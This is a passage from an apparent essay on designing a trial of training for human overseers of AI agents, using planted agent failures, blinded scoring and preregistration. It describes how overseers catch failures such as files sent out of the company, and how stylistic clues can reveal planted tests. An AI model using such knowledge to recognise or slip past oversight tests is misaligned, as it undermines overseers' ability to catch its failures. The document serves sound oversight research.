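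Over the next eight weeks, each overseer would handle about 200 ordinary sessions, with four planted failures among them. The failures would be of kinds that neither course had covered, and all would involve an agent from a different developer. Some should be detectable with a check from the course, such as opening a file before it leaves the company, and others should require a new check. Some sessions without failures would also look suspicious, so that indiscriminate caution would lead to false alarms.

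About 40 overseers would need to finish in each group to detect a rise in d′ from 1.41 to 1.93. That number is enough because the thousands of sound sessions would give a precise estimate of the false alarm rate. Four failures per person are too few to calculate a useful d′ for each overseer, so researchers would estimate d′ for each group with a statistical model that allows individuals to differ.

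Several details would protect the result:

- **No test beforehand.** A single staged failure can change how people check, as it did in Berlin, so a pre-test would partly train the comparison group.
- **No feedback on misses until the end.** Otherwise, everyone would be learning from the planted failures. If an overseer stops one, a coordinator should take over the report so that nobody spends the afternoon investigating it.
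- **Scoring by people who don't know which course the overseer took.** They would judge the written diagnoses and decide whether each intervention was appropriate.
- **Analysis by assigned course.** People who miss the training should stay in their original group, for the same reason that the assigned dates were preferable in Scotland.
- **Preregistration.** The researchers would publish the main measure, the definition of a failure and the planned analysis before collecting any data.

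Preregistration is useful even when nobody intends to cheat. During one of their studies, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues realised that "insufficient information" was a reasonable answer to several questions they had planned to mark right or wrong. They decided which questions these were before analysing the results, but a short pilot could have exposed the problem earlier.

Comparing early and late planted failures would give a rough idea of whether the benefit fades. If the training made no difference at work, the reason could be the new agent, the new kinds of failure or the delay. Another simulator session could help separate these explanations by testing both groups on old and new failures with each agent. It should come last because it would also train everyone who took part.

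People recruited online would be a poor substitute for working overseers. When Stringham and colleagues tried to recruit paid online workers for their study of AI errors, some gave nonsensical reasons for their answers and others ignored the instructions. After rewriting the instructions, the researchers trusted only two of six responses.

Few companies have 80 overseers to spare, so several would probably have to run the trial together and randomise within each company. A company with five overseers could plant a failure for each one every ten working days, or 100 a year. That would be enough to show whether they were missing half of the failures or nearly all of them. But to detect a rise from 50% to 70% in the share of failures caught, the company would need a year of results before the training and a year after, and by then it would probably have replaced the agent.

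Regulators face a similar choice between evidence that is easy to collect and evidence that is more reliable. In *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025) compare a checklist, with items such as whether the overseer has received adequate training, with a test of whether overseers actually detect and override bad outputs. They worry that ineffective oversight could pass a checklist. They add that realistic tests need specialist skills, may not apply to other workplaces and might have to be repeated whenever the system or the staff change. A shared trial could reduce this work by establishing which courses are effective, leaving each company to check that its own overseers can do the basics.

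### The limits of planted failures

A planted failure is a good measure only if overseers can't tell that it is planted. Small clues, such as invented customer names or an agent that writes in a slightly different style, are enough to give it away. *ReplayRCA* had a potential clue in its agents' styles. Most of the successful runs came from one unusually capable agent and all the failing runs came from others, so a supervisor could have done well by recognising the capable agent's style. *ReplayRCA* tested for this by adding successful runs from the weaker agents. Supervisors intervened in only 8% of those runs, compared with 18% of the capable agent's successful runs, so they were evidently not relying on style.

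A company could make a similar check by mixing planted failures with real near-misses and asking experienced staff to sort them. If the staff can tell them apart, the hit rate partly measures skill at spotting fakes. Even if they can't, failures would be more common in the trial than in ordinary work, and people intervene more readily when failures are common. Hit rates would therefore probably be higher in the trial, although the comparison between the two courses would still be fair.

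Planted failures also require logging which files each person opened, how long they spent and what they missed. If managers used these records to rank or dismiss people, overseers would have reason to stop every doubtful run and hide real mistakes, which would make both the measurements and the oversight worse. Researchers should ask staff to consent to failures being planted at unspecified times, and give managers only group results. People who know they are in a trial may be more careful than usual, but this should affect both groups.

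The longer a company tests overseers with planted failures, the more likely its training is to drift towards those failures. If most of them are oversized files, instructors will teach people to look for oversized files, and the hit rate will rise even if nobody gets better at noticing a reversed login check. The people who write the planted failures should therefore not teach the course, and they should keep adding new kinds. The first results on each new kind are the most informative, because neither the overseers nor their instructors have had a chance to prepare for it.
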